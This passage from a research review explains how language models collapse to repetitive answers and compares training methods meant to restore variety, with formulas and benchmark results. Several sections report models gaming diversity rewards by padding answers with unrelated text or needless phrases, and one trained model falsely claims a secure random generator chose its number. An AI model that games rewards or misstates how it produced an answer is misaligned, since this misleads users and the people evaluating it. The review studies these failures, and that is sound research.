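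The average distance between answers can be the same whether or not a model repeats itself. Suppose that unrelated jokes have a distance of 1 and identical ones a distance of 0. If a model tells two unrelated jokes twice each, four of the six pairs are unrelated, so the average distance is 0.67. Four moderately different jokes, each 0.67 from the others, have the same average. Chen and colleagues instead reward a determinant, which measures the volume that the embeddings span and shrinks when some of them are nearly identical. With this reward, the model recommended 11 cities, though three of them still accounted for 86 answers.

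*Forty Shades of Blue* (2026) uses a simpler method, MoDA, which rewards each answer for its distance from its nearest neighbour, the measure that ReDiPO uses to choose pairs. The two jokes told twice would each get 0, while the four moderately different jokes would get 0.67. MoDA also has a quality gate that adapts to the prompt. Before training, a reward model scores five answers from the original model, and the gate is set somewhat above the lowest score. Because this bar is fairly low, MoDA also rewards quality separately.

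During training, six copies of each prompt carry different instructions, from "You are role 1" to "You are role 6". The numbers have no assigned meaning, and the model learns to answer differently under each. When asked for a shade of blue 100 times, a trained Qwen3 8B model named 40 different shades, up from 18 before training. On held-out Infinity-Chat prompts, the average distance between answers rose from 0.13 to 0.48, compared with 0.27 for DivPO and about 0.2 for DARLING. The model's average score on seven general tests also rose, from 62.9% to 73.2%.

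The gains were uneven. When the task was to propose ideas for scientific papers, distance rose only from 0.16 to 0.18, and quality fell slightly. When the model reasoned before answering, distance on NoveltyBench tripled, but quality fell from 4.90 to 3.39. In one published example, the original model was asked six times for a well-received book and named *To Kill a Mockingbird* every time. The trained model named six different books, but four had "night" or "midnight" in the title.

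The role numbers let a developer turn variety off for factual questions. But a request without one gets the model's standard behaviour, so an application has to add a random role number to give different users different jokes.

### Role-play and short stories

*Pairwise Preference Reward and Group-Based Diversity Enhancement for Superior Open-Ended Generation* (Cao, Peng and colleagues, 2026) uses an AI judge to compare answers in pairs, because scores for role-play are hard to make consistent. The judge sees each pair in both orders, and training ignores the pair if the verdict changes. An answer also earns a diversity bonus for its distance from the centre of its subgroup, but only if the subgroup is spread out enough.

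For a 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model, answers to the same prompt formed an average of 3.28 clusters before training, 1.98 after GRPO and 2.27 after this method, PPR-GDE. PPR-GDE therefore reduced the loss of variety but didn't prevent it. The model kept to its character's style better than before, but its score for general response quality fell from 3.11 to 2.60.

PPR-GDE adds a diversity bonus to the preference reward. When Cao and colleagues replaced the pairwise comparisons with ordinary scores, the number of clusters rose to 7.67, but the style score fell from 4.99 to 4.22. The diversity bonus had come to dominate the reward, which is the main risk of adding the two together.

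A reward can reinforce only what the model already writes at least occasionally. Solati Dehkordi and Lampos (2026) therefore widen the model's range first in *Improving Diversity in LLM Short Story Generation*. Their method, DivLM, continues pretraining a base model on 18 million tokens of fiction. It then restores the ability to follow instructions by adding 60% of the difference between the weights of the chat model and those of the original base model.

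In the second phase, the model writes ten stories per prompt. A story passes the quality gate if it meets at least two of three conditions: it follows the prompt, it is complete, and it contains no commentary about itself. Stories that pass earn a diversity reward based on genre, style, tone and names. An AI judge labels each story's genre, style and tone, and the reward for each of these is highest when the labels are spread evenly. If eight of the ten stories are sombre and two are humorous, each sombre story gets 0.33 for tone and each humorous one gets 0.83. A story that ignores the prompt can still earn the diversity reward if it meets the other two conditions, although in tests 98% of stories followed the prompt.

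| Llama 3.1 8B | Average diversity reward | Complete stories |
|---|---|---|
| Original chat model | 0.38 | 73% |
| Pretraining on fiction only | 0.57 | 11% |
| Reinforcement learning only | 0.45 | 99% |
| Both (DivLM) | 0.71 | 99% |

Much of the variety came from pretraining, and reinforcement learning taught the model to finish its stories again. Human raters gave DivLM 3.87 out of 5 for diversity, compared with 2.82 for the determinant method and 2.95 for deviation-weighted DPO. Its quality score of 4.02 was almost the same as the determinant method's. The raters didn't score the original chat model, so these ratings don't show how much people would notice the improvement over it. None of the four rewards measures plot, so sombre and humorous stories with different names could still have the same plot.

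### Differences that only look like variety

Models often find easier ways to earn a diversity reward than producing new ideas. Chen and colleagues rewarded a model for variety and for correct final answers to school mathematics problems. It learned to solve the problem and then add unrelated text, such as a question about powers of 5 after one about gold and silver coins. The researchers then reduced the diversity reward for answers that didn't resemble the prompt. The model began adding text that was only superficially related, such as a question about Bobby's dog after one about his lunch breaks. This stopped when a reward model scored the whole answer, replacing a program that checked only the final number.

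Rewarding new word sequences encourages similar padding. When Li and colleagues replaced their classifier with a count of four-word sequences that appear in no other answer, the model added reflections on how hard the problem was, or text in another language. Its accuracy on a single attempt fell below that of ordinary GRPO. On NoveltyBench, the word-based reward gave 3.59 distinct answers, compared with 5.49 for the classifier. The classifier gives no reward for different wording if it detects that the meaning is the same.

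Other designs block specific ways of gaming the reward. MoDA subtracts points for excessive length, switching languages and mentioning the role number. PPR-GDE reduces the reward for long winning answers, so one twice as long as the shortest winner in its group gets half as much. DivLM limits how much adding names can raise a story's score. Stray foreign words aren't unique to diversity rewards, though. *Rubric Curriculum RL* (2026) reports non-English tokens in stories by models trained on their own quality judgements.

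These defences don't stop all padding. Another model, GLM-4-9B, learned during MoDA training to open answers with needless phrases such as "As a model", because the reward model scored long answers higher. Removing the phrases raised its quality score on NoveltyBench from 2.74 to 3.30, still below the 4.14 it had before training.

DARLING's printed examples show a similar problem. A user asks for one shop that sells leather wallets and says no explanation is needed. The original Llama 70B model answers "Amazon" four times. The trained model suggests three different brands in four answers but justifies each one at length. When asked to pick a number, the trained model gives 53, 73, 67 and 53, whereas the original always gives 53. But three of the four new answers falsely state that a cryptographically strong random number generator produced the number. To check for this kind of padding, researchers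 could count distinct answers using only the shop or the number, and have people check the explanations separately.

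## Can the training objective aim at a spread of answers?

A diversity reward works against an objective that otherwise favours whichever answer scores highest. Some researchers have instead rewritten the objective so that even a perfectly trained model would give many different answers. Their argument holds even without typicality bias, because the usual objective still trains a model to give one answer almost every time when only a modest majority of raters prefer it.

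### How a 60/40 split becomes near unanimity

Suppose 60% of raters prefer the joke about the mugged coffee to the one about Moses, simply because they find it funnier, and the reference model tells both equally often. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the gap in reward is log(0.6/0.4), or 0.405. At the optimum of the KL-penalised objective, the odds of the mugged coffee joke against the other are

$$\exp(0.405/\beta) = 1.5^{1/\beta}$$

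Training therefore raises the raters' odds of 1.5 to the power 1/β.

| β | Odds of the preferred joke | How often the model tells it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5 to 1 | 60% |
| 0.5 | 2.25 to 1 | 69% |
| 0.1 | 58 to 1 | 98.3% |
| 0.01 | 4 × 10¹⁷ to 1 | practically always |

Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment*, report that β usually ranges from 0.01 to 0.1. They calculate that at 0.1, an 80/20 split among raters becomes a split of 99.9999% to 0.0001% in the model's answers.

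This amplification can be useful when the minority of raters were careless, because following the majority removes their mistakes. Raters disagreed on about 37% of comparisons in the dataset that Slocum and colleagues used, and other researchers attribute much of that disagreement to random error. But following the majority also overrides preferences that aren't mistakes, such as a preference for the Moses joke.

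Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*, call the extreme case preference collapse, in which minority preferences have almost no effect on the model's output. They show that it can happen even when the reward model represents the raters' preferences perfectly. Setting β to 1 isn't enough to prevent it, because the reference model's probabilities still affect the result. If the reference model tells the mugged coffee joke 90% of the time, the 60/40 split becomes 93/7. If it tells the Moses joke 90% of the time, the tuned model tells the coffee joke only 14% of the time, even though most raters prefer it.

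When Xiao and colleagues sampled pairs of answers from Llama 2 7B, the reference model often gave one answer nearly all of the pair's combined probability, while the reward model's preferences were much more even. They suspect that differences in length are responsible. If so, these lopsided pairs are weak evidence of whether the model favours one idea over another.

By contrast, *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) proves that a KL penalty prevents mode collapse, but only in the sense that every answer with some probability under the reference model keeps some. The Moses joke in the last row of the table keeps some probability too, but so little that no user would ever see it.

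### Giving all good answers the same probability

GX-Chen and colleagues conclude from the same formula that if the best solution to the objective is concentrated, more data, more exploration and better optimisation won't restore variety. Reversing the direction of the KL divergence, which many researchers expected to help, isn't enough either. This changes the shape of the optimum, but it can still favour a single answer.

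Their remedy, Mode Anchored Reward Augmentation (MARA), changes the rewards of all answers above a quality threshold. It takes the good answer that is most probable under the reference model as an anchor, $z$, and gives each good answer $y$ the reward

$$\bar r(y) = r(z) + \beta \log \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(z)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}$$

The bonus exactly offsets the reference model's preference for the anchor, so all answers above the quality threshold are equally probable at the optimum, even if some are better than others. In the earlier example of four coffee jokes, with β at 0.1, the rarest joke gets a bonus of 0.14 points, exactly enough to make it as probable as the most common one.

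GX-Chen and colleagues rewarded a 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model for answering either 1 or 2. With the ordinary objective, all but one run ended up giving only one number, usually 1, which the model already favoured. Many runs with MARA gave both about equally often. The ordinary runs probably lost more variety than the objective required, since two answers with equal rewards should keep their original odds. *The Reasoning-Creativity Trade-off* (Ruiz Luyten and van der Schaar, 2026) offers an explanation. In its analysis of GRPO, the odds between equally correct answers stay the same on average, but nothing corrects a chance imbalance in a batch, so the odds can drift until one answer disappears.

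The results for chat were less clear. GX-Chen and colleagues trained a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on real user prompts and counted its distinct answers to creative questions. The average was 4.01 before training, 3.96 after GRPO and 4.14 after MARA with the usual KL penalty, with standard errors of about 0.25. MARA with the reversed KL reached 4.62. Both versions of MARA also scored higher than GRPO under a reward model not used in training. But embedding distance fell from 0.220 before training to 0.186 and 0.193 after the two versions of MARA, about the same as after GRPO, so MARA did not clearly make the answers more varied in meaning.

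### Separating entropy from the reference model

The KL penalty combines two effects, which a short identity makes visible:

$$-\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}) = H(\pi) + \sum_y \pi(y) \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)$$

Here $H(\pi) = -\sum_y \pi(y)\log\pi(y)$ is the entropy, which is highest when all answers are equally probable. The other term pulls the model towards answers that are likely under the reference model. The usual objective gives both terms the weight β. With separate weights, $a$ for entropy and $b$ for the pull, it becomes

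$$\max_\pi \; \sum_y \pi(y)\, r(y) + a\,H(\pi) + b \sum_y \pi(y)\log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)$$

Repeating the earlier derivation, with λ again as the Lagrange multiplier, gives

$$r(y) - a\big(\log \pi(y) + 1\big) + b \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y) + \lambda = 0$$

and therefore

$$\pi^*(y) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)^{\,b/a}\, \exp\!\big(r(y)/a\big)$$

A developer can now reduce the amplification of the raters' split by raising $a$, without strengthening the pull towards the reference model. If the reward also contains a typicality term, $\alpha \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)$, the optimum is

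$$\pi^*(y) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)^{\,(b+\alpha)/a}\, \exp\!\big(r_{\text{true}}(y)/a\big)$$

Setting $b = a - \alpha$ returns the exponent to 1, which cancels the bias. For example, if $a$ is 0.1 and $\alpha$ is 0.04, the usual choice of $b = 0.1$ gives an exponent of 1.4, while $b = 0.06$ gives 1. Equally good answers then keep the odds they had under the reference model. But the 60/40 split still becomes 98/2, because $1/a$ is still 10.

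The cancellation is hard to use in practice because the α that matches the HelpSteer estimate depends on an answer's length. With $a$ at 0.1, the right $b$ is 0.097 for 200 tokens, 0.072 for 20 tokens and −0.47 for one token. A negative $b$ would reward the model for text improbable under the reference model, including nonsense. No single $b$ works for all lengths, so subtracting the per-token typicality from the reward would be simpler. The cancellation also works only if typicality under the reference model matches typicality as raters experience it.

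Slocum and colleagues proposed these separate weights to represent minority views, not to cancel typicality bias. Their method, Soft Preference Learning, keeps $b$ at 0.1 and raises $a$. The ratio $a/b$ works like a temperature applied to whole answers instead of single tokens. If the reference model produces two jokes equally often, the 60/40 split becomes 88/12 at $a = 0.2$, instead of 98/2, and stays at 60/40 at $a = 1$.

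They used Soft Preference Learning to train a 7-billion-parameter Mistral chat model on human preference data with different values of $a$, and compared the results with ordinary DPO at different sampling temperatures. Pairing three measures of quality with three of diversity gave nine comparisons, and Soft Preference Learning had the better trade-off in all nine. It beat min-p and two similar sampling methods in six. When asked for a two-sentence story about a doctor, the DPO model often named the doctor Amelia. Raising its temperature to 1.4 produced new names but also strings of garbled text, whereas Soft Preference Learning varied the names with far fewer errors. Quality fell at high values of $a$, and the best results came from values well below 1.

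Ordinary DPO did better on mathematics problems of easy or medium difficulty. On the hardest school problems, Soft Preference Learning solved more within 128 attempts, by a margin of 10%. This second result probably rests on few problems, because the researchers drew only 200 from the dataset and counted as hard only those that another model had needed more than 64 attempts to solve.

The same weights can also reduce variety. Omura, Fujita and Kataoka (2025), in *Entropy Controllable Direct Preference Optimization*, mostly set $a$ below $b$ to make a model more decisive. The share of distinct two-word sequences was 57% when $a/b$ was 0.8, 63% when it was 1 and 69% when it was 1.2. Their best scores on tests of mathematics, coding, knowledge and following instructions came at a ratio of 0.9 or 0.95, although the gain in mathematics was within the variation between runs.

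### Reproducing the raters' split

Xiao and colleagues ask what penalty would make a model give each answer as often as raters prefer it. They call this preference matching. The target is

$$\pi^*(y) = \frac{e^{r(y)}}{\sum_{y'} e^{r(y')}}$$

which for two answers is the Bradley-Terry formula itself, so a 60/40 split among raters gives a 60/40 split in the model. To find the penalty, they write the objective as the average of $r(y) + R(\pi(y))$ with an unknown function $R$, and require the target to be its optimum. This leads to the differential equation

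$$\pi R''(\pi) + 2R'(\pi) + \frac{1}{\pi} = 0$$

Its solutions are $-\log \pi + C_1 + C_2/\pi$. The terms with constants add the same amount to the objective whatever the model does. The remaining term is $-\log \pi$, and its average is the entropy. Preference matching is therefore the case where $a$ is 1 and $b$ is 0.

Removing the reference model altogether can lead a model to produce nonsense. If a good joke scores 5 points more than a nonsensical string, the target makes it 148 times as probable, but there are vastly more than 148 nonsensical strings for every good joke, so together they are more probable. A small model, OPT-1.3B, stopped producing natural text after training with this objective. Its perplexity was 2,344, compared with about 7 after ordinary training.

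Xiao and colleagues therefore restored the pull towards the reference model for text that is very improbable under that model, and kept the pure entropy term for everything else. They measured how far the tuned model's preferences between two answers were from the reward model's. This divergence fell from 2.23 with the ordinary objective to 1.57 for Llama 2 7B, and from 1.16 to 0.68 for OPT. When they scaled up the rewards for Llama tenfold, as happens when β is 0.1, the best reduction was smaller, from 1.53 to 1.33.

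Matching the raters more closely did not make Llama's output more random. In the run that reached 1.57, its measured entropy was 0.79, compared with 1.05 after ordinary training, and its answers were more than twice as long. The experiment is stronger evidence for the claim about matching preferences than for any claim about variety.

Preference matching also keeps any bias in the ratings, though it doesn't amplify it. If one of two equally correct answers were one standard deviation more typical, a model that matched the HelpSteer raters would give that answer 59% of the time, compared with 97% for a model trained with a β of 0.1 from a reference model that favored neither answer. Preference matching is unsuitable for factual questions, because a wrong answer that 20% of raters preferred would appear in 20% of replies. Xiao and colleagues restrict it to questions without a single correct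 answer.

### Dividing the reward by how common an answer is

Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, aim to make each answer's probability proportional to its reward. An answer with a reward of 3 would appear three times as often as one with a reward of 1. Under the usual objective with a β of 0.1, that 2-point gap would multiply the higher-reward answer's odds by $e^{20}$.

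Their method, inverse probability scaling, is meant to counter a feedback loop in which common answers appear more often in training, receive more updates and become more common still. It divides each reward by the answer's frequency in the group. Suppose a model tells the mugged coffee joke six times in eight answers and two other jokes once each, and every answer earns a reward of 1. In ordinary GRPO, every advantage is zero. After scaling, the reward is 1/0.75 = 1.33 for the mugged coffee joke and 1/0.125 = 8 for each of the others. The group average is 3, so the advantages are −1.67 for the common joke and +5 for each rare one.

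Sinha and colleagues tested this on HypoSpace, a set of reasoning tasks whose many valid answers a program can list. The table shows the share of all valid answers that each trained model found.

| Task | GRPO | With inverse probability scaling |
|---|---|---|
| Causal graphs that fit experimental data | 16.0% | 43.9% |
| 3D structures that fit a view from above | 31.6% | 90.0% |
| Logical rules that fit genetic observations | 9.5% | 60.7% |

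These are large gains, but the claim that collapse is inevitable is too strong for ordinary preference tuning. The proof covers training on average reward alone, while ordinary preference tuning adds a KL penalty, which changes the optimum. The claim is more relevant to newer methods that drop the penalty.

Results on designing drug molecules are also hard to interpret. In experiments by Sinha and colleagues, the standard method, REINVENT, needed more than 5,000 evaluations to find 100 good molecules on one task, while their own method needed 773. In experiments by GX-Chen and colleagues on a task with the same name and threshold, REINVENT needed only 1,427 and MARA 1,407. The set-ups must have differed, so part of the gain that Sinha and colleagues found may come from a weak baseline.

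Inverse probability scaling works best when answers repeat exactly. Eight stories with the same plot but different wording would each have a frequency of 1/8, and scaling would change nothing. A developer would need a classifier like DARLING's to group them first. The method also needs rewards with a meaningful zero, which Bradley-Terry scores lack.

### The most variety at a given quality

Pan, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Quality-Constrained Entropy Maximization Policy Optimization for LLM Diversity*, look for the distribution with the highest entropy whose average reward is at least as high as the usual objective would achieve. The usual optimum meets this condition itself, so the new one must have at least as much entropy. It has the form

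$$\pi^*(y) \propto \exp(\lambda\, r(y))$$

which corresponds to $a = 1/\lambda$ and $b = 0$. A second version also limits the KL divergence from the reference model, and its optimum raises the reference probabilities to a power between 0 and 1. Both are special cases of the formula with separate weights.

Pan and colleagues trained four small chat models on UltraFeedback. The table shows the two larger ones. Diversity is the average of scores for vocabulary, meaning and sentence structure, and GPT-4o rated quality out of 10.

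| Training | Llama 3.1 8B: diversity | Quality | Qwen2.5 7B: diversity | Quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39.5 | 7.67 | 37.3 | 7.78 |
| Usual objective | 38.0 | 7.80 | 37.0 | 7.90 |
| Soft Preference Learning | 37.2 | 6.71 | 40.8 | 7.82 |
| Entropy maximisation | 39.2 | 7.84 | 38.7 | 7.92 |
| Entropy maximisation with KL limit | 39.7 | 7.31 | 38.3 | 7.96 |

Entropy maximisation gave more diverse answers than the usual objective on all four models, at similar or better quality. Soft Preference Learning had the highest diversity on Qwen but the lowest on Llama, where quality also dropped by about a point.

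The theory doesn't fully explain these gains. It assumes a λ that just meets the quality condition, but the researchers set $1/\lambda$ to 0.004 by hand. At the optimum for that value, a 60/40 split would become even more lopsided than with the usual objective at a β of 0.01. Some of the variety probably survived because training stopped well before the optimum. With $1/\lambda$ this low, even a small deficit in reward makes an answer extremely improbable, which also explains why these models, unlike Xiao's OPT model, didn't produce nonsense.

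When Pan and colleagues used reinforcement learning on mathematics problems, entropy rose too far and rewards fell sharply. Training became stable once they encouraged entropy only when answers were correct. The resulting models solved about as many problems on one attempt as an ordinarily trained model, and more when allowed many attempts.

### Training a model to sample what it states

Arabi and colleagues let the prompt set the target. A user might ask for heads 70% of the time and tails 30%, and training moves the model's actual choices towards those proportions. The objective is to minimise the squared distance between the two distributions,

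$$\sum_x \big(\pi(x) - q(x)\big)^2$$

where $q(x)$ is the stated probability of outcome $x$. Scoring a whole group of answers by this distance wouldn't work with GRPO, because every answer would get the same score and subtracting the average would leave nothing. So each answer gets its own reward,

$$A_i = 2\big(q(x_i) - \hat p_{-i}(x_i)\big)$$

where $\hat p_{-i}(x_i)$ is how often the same outcome appears among the other answers in the group. Suppose a model asked for the 70/30 coin gives nine heads and two tails. Each head sees eight heads among the ten other answers, so its reward is 2(0.7 − 0.8) = −0.2. Each tail sees one other tail, so its reward is 2(0.3 − 0.1) = +0.4. The size of the reward matters as well as its sign. When the researchers kept only the sign, the model failed to learn distributions with many rare outcomes.

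They used the new reward to train the small Qwen model that had given a 67.8% probability of heads for a coin that should land heads 0.5% of the time. Training lowered this to 4.1%, still about eight times too high. On 100 distributions from families not used in training, the median error fell from 0.589 to 0.376. Ordinary supervised training on the target probabilities reduced the error to 0.406, but it also lowered the model's score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, from 58.4% to 48.2%. With the new reward, the score stayed at 58.3%.

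In a separate run, Arabi and colleagues trained the model on survey questions and on draws from an urn of coloured balls. This removed 80% to 92% of the error on new prompts of the same kinds, and 61% to 72% on a book-preference task not included in the training. The error also fell by more than half when the prompt gave only the context, such as a respondent's country, and the model had to infer the proportions. The model's MMLU score fell by 2.1 points.

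### Which spread is the right one?

These objectives can lead to very different results for the same two jokes. Suppose the Moses joke and the mugged coffee joke are the only possible answers. The reference model tells the Moses joke 20% of the time and the mugged coffee joke 80% of the time, while 60% of raters prefer the Moses joke. The table shows how often a perfectly trained model would tell the Moses joke under each objective.

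| Objective | Share for the Moses joke |
|---|---|
| No preference tuning | 20% |
| Usual objective, β = 0.1 | 94% |
| Soft Preference Learning, $a$ = 0.2, $b$ = 0.1 | 79% |
| Preference matching | 60% |
| Entropy maximisation, with the usual objective's average reward | 94% |
| MARA, if both jokes pass the threshold | 50% |
| Inverse probability scaling, if both jokes earn a reward of 1 | 50% |
| Training on stated distributions | Whatever the user asks for |

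Entropy maximisation gives the same result as the usual objective here because, with only two answers, fixing the average reward also fixes the split between them. If there were several equally good jokes, the results would differ, since entropy maximisation would make the model tell them all equally often.

Keeping the reference model's proportions makes sense for a developer who trusts them, but they partly reflect how often a joke appears online or in the SFT data. The raters' proportions are a better target for taste and opinion if the raters resemble the people whose views matter. An even spread avoids both sources of bias, but someone still has to decide which answers are good enough to include. If the reward model underrates unusual jokes, they may fall below MARA's threshold and get no help.

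An even spread also depends on what counts as one answer. Ten wordings of the mugged coffee joke have the same entropy as ten unrelated jokes. Ruiz Luyten and van der Schaar therefore combine entropy with a penalty on the average similarity between answers:

$$-\sum_{y,\,y'} k(y,y')\,\pi(y)\,\pi(y')$$

Here $k(y,y')$ is high when two answers are similar. The penalty lowers the value of telling ten versions of one joke, but the developer has to choose a similarity measure, which brings the difficulties of using embeddings or classifiers.

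Letting the user choose the target distribution suits simulated surveys and games of chance. But few users could list every acceptable coffee joke and give each a probability, and the method of Arabi and colleagues so far works only with a finite list of possible outcomes. They suggest extending it to free text by using a set of example answers as the target and measuring how similar the model's answers are to them. A developer could then use jokes or stories by many people as the target, without asking raters which one is best.

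## Does more variety cost helpfulness, reliability or safety?

A training objective that makes a model tell a wider variety of coffee jokes could also make it name different cities as the capital of France if a developer applied it to every prompt. The harm from added variety therefore depends on which prompts the developer applies the objective to.

### When variety is wanted

Jain, Lanchantin and colleagues (2026), in *Task-Dependent Evaluation of LLM Output Homogenization*, sort requests into eight types by what a user would count as a meaningfully different answer. They prompt the model to classify a request by type, then write five answers in one list, following an instruction for that type. For example, the model must give five methods for a mathematics problem but keep the answer the same for a question with one right answer.

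The table compares five separate requests to Claude Sonnet 4 with one of these tailored lists. AI judges counted the different answers and scored quality from 1 to 5, using a checklist written for each prompt.

| Type of request | Example | What may vary | Different answers in five: separate → list | Quality: separate → list |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One right answer | The largest Spanish-speaking country | Only the wording | 1.28 → 1.08 | 3.09 → 3.26 |
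| Many right answers | Any Spanish-speaking country | The answer | 1.19 → 5.00 | 4.67 → 4.35 |
| Random choice | A roll of a die | The option | 2.14 → 5.00 | 4.23 → 4.37 |
| Problem with one solution | The number of divisors of 196 | The method | 1.04 → 1.85 | 4.33 → 4.17 |
| Open problem or design | A comfortable room that uses little energy | The solution | 1.40 → 4.86 | 4.76 → 4.03 |
| Encyclopedia question | Why Isaac Newton is famous | The factual perspective | 1.13 → 2.61 | 4.45 → 3.79 |
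| Creative writing | A riddle | Plot, tone, genre and so on | 1.47 → 4.20 | 4.73 → 4.60 |
| Advice or opinion | A Mother's Day gift | The viewpoint | 1.25 → 4.32 | 4.85 → 4.24 |

As with NoveltyBench's die prompt, a list of random choices that never repeats one is too varied.

To check the types against people's judgement, Jain and colleagues had 22 people label 105 pairs of answers as the same or different. Half the people saw the definition for the relevant type, and the other half saw only a general one. The two groups' majority votes had a correlation of 0.90, so the types match distinctions that people make without seeing the specific definitions. AI judges that were given the types agreed with the votes of the general-definition group better (0.90 to 0.94) than embedding distance (0.78) or NoveltyBench's classifier (0.60) did. People agreed with one another least about creative writing,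 the type for which most of the remedies were designed.

### Training can add variety in the wrong place

Jain and colleagues also further trained Llama 3.1 8B on 10,000 real user prompts and counted different answers by type. They conclude that variety, measured this way, doesn't have to collapse during preference tuning. The results for three of the types show that an average can mislead.

| Further training | One right answer | Creative writing | Advice or opinion |
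|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.45 | 2.51 | 1.78 |
| DPO | 3.43 | 3.31 | 2.22 |
| GRPO | 4.00 | 1.67 | 1.36 |
| DARLING | 4.26 | 3.53 | 1.89 |
| DARLING with judges that know the type | 3.89 | 4.36 | 3.32 |

GRPO, an ordinary form of preference training, made stories more alike and factual answers less alike, the opposite of what a user would want. DARLING, which rewards variety, made stories varied again but made factual answers slightly less consistent than GRPO had. Most of the unwanted variation came from GRPO, which raised the number of different factual answers from 1.45 to 4.00.

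The outcome also depends on the training prompts. When Jain and colleagues ran GRPO on prompts from UltraFeedback, creative writing stayed at 2.58, but factual answers still rose to 3.94. The starting model had already been through preference tuning, so the experiment shows only the effect of another round.

Nearly all the one-answer questions came from SimpleQA, a set of hard questions with short factual answers. Before the training, Llama got only about 3% of these right, so the training mostly replaced one repeated wrong guess with several different wrong guesses. This barely lowers accuracy, and a user who asks twice may notice that the model is guessing. The same change would do more harm on questions the model usually gets right.

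### Helpfulness

Researchers measure quality on different scales, so the next table shows variety and quality as percentage changes from the same model without the remedy. Small differences between rows mean little.

| Remedy | Change in variety | Change in quality |
|---|---|---|
| Verbalized Sampling, stories | +56% | −5% |
| Verbalized Sampling, jokes | +108% | −1% |
| Listing all answers, a model picked at random | +103% | −24% |
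| Tailored lists, Claude Sonnet 4, all types except one right answer | +189% | −8% |
| ReDiPO, Qwen3 4B | +134% | −6% |
| *CREATIVEINSTRUCT*, Llama 3.1 8B | +48% | −15% (relevance to the prompt) |
| MoDA, with reasoning before the answer | about +200% | −31% |
| Soft Preference Learning, Llama 3.1 8B | −6% | −13% |
| Entropy maximisation, Llama 3.1 8B | −1% | +2% |
| Team-GRPO, groups of eight | +5% | +15% |
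| DARLING, Llama 3.1 8B | +4% | +73% (preferred to GPT-4 Turbo) |
| DARLING, Llama 3.3 70B | +44% | +80% (preferred to GPT-4 Turbo) |

Quality fell by 1% to 31% in every row where variety more than doubled. Smaller gains in variety don't always lower quality. ReDiPO raised variety by 33% to 44% on two other models, and their conversation scores improved slightly.

The large quality gains at the bottom of the table come mainly from training on a reward model's scores, which would raise quality even without a reward for variety, so ordinary GRPO is the fairer comparison. Team-GRPO's first answers scored 4% lower than ordinary GRPO's, while DARLING's answers won more often, partly because of a change unrelated to variety in how it calculates advantages.

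Averages across models also hide larger drops in quality among weaker models. With Verbalized Sampling, story quality hardly changed for Gemini 2.5 Pro (65.8 to 65.9) but fell from 43.8 to 37.8 for Llama 3.1 70B and from 50.1 to 43.4 for GPT-4.1 mini. Zhang and colleagues also found that longer lists lowered the quality of poems. Writing several good answers at once seems to be harder than writing one, and weaker models do it worse.

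### Can the quality scores be trusted?

Language models or reward models produced almost all of these quality scores. If they score predictable text higher, as some AI judges do, they will overstate how much variety lowers quality. They can also score a particular model too highly. Claude 3.7 Sonnet was both the judge for Verbalized Sampling and one of the tested models. The score for its poems rose from 60.6 to 69.7 with the method, while Claude Sonnet 4's stayed at about 61. The rise could reflect a real improvement or the judge's bias towards its own output.

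Jain and colleagues argue that much of the apparent trade-off comes from using one general measure for every task. When GPT-4o wrote tailored lists of advice, a reward model's average score fell from 0.98, well above that model's usual level, to −0.91, well below it. Scores from judges with checklists fell only from 4.78 to 4.12. The paper understates the remaining trade-off by calling it negligible. GPT-4o's checklist score for open problems fell from 4.66 to 3.66, and its average over the seven task types where variety is wanted fell by about half a point.

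Part of that loss may come from the limit of 1,024 tokens per request, because five answers in one list had to share the space that was available to a single answer. When GPT-4o instead wrote its five answers one at a time, each with its own limit, the average fell by only a quarter of a point.

A lower average also matters less to someone who reads the whole list. Suppose the quality of a model's stories has a standard deviation of 5 points. The best of five independent stories would then average 5.8 points above the mean, which more than makes up for the 2.8 points lost with Verbalized Sampling. But the reader has to be able to tell which story is best. Someone who sees only one story, picked at random, gets the lower average quality.

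### Accuracy on one attempt and on many

Zhang and colleagues tested whether Verbalized Sampling makes models less accurate, using 300 factual questions from SimpleQA, although they call this a test of commonsense reasoning. Each method produced five answers per question, and the results are averaged across nine models.

| Prompt | Top answer right | At least one of five right |
|---|---|---|
| Direct request | 31.0% | 43.0% |
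| Reason first, then one answer | 34.2% | 47.3% |
| Plain list | 31.3% | 43.8% |
| Verbalized Sampling | 32.9% | 44.8% |
| VS-CoT | 34.8% | 48.5% |

Accuracy didn't fall on average, though it did for some models. Gemini 2.5 Flash rose from 18.3% to 25.0%, while Qwen3 235B fell from 41.6% to 38.1%.

But the test scores only the answer the model rated most probable, while the method gets its variety by drawing other answers too. If all five answers in a list were different, at most one could be right, and picking one at random with equal chances would be right only about 9% of the time (44.8% divided by five). Drawing by the stated probabilities should do better than that, but probably worse than always taking the top answer. The result therefore supports using the method on factual questions only if software keeps the top answer, which removes the variety.

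Questions with many right answers leave more room for variety. On such questions, Zhang and colleagues found that the share of correct answers fell from 100% with direct requests to 96% with either kind of list.

In mathematics, a model can solve more problems when given many attempts but fewer when given only one, as the results for Soft Preference Learning suggested. Suppose one model always solves half of a set of problems and never solves the rest, while another has a 30% chance of solving any problem on each attempt. The first solves 50% of the problems whether it gets one attempt or ten. The second solves an average of 30% on one attempt, but about 97% at least once in ten. The second is more useful if a program can check the answers, as with computer-checked proofs, but the first is better for someone who asks once and can't check the answer.

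### Being right every time

Many uses need every answer to be right, not just one. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) measured this with 544 questions that people find easy, some about images, grouped in families of four close variants. The five best of 18 models answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try, and they always got at least one of four tries within a family right. When all four had to be right, their scores averaged 85.8% and ranged from 80.5% to 92.4%.

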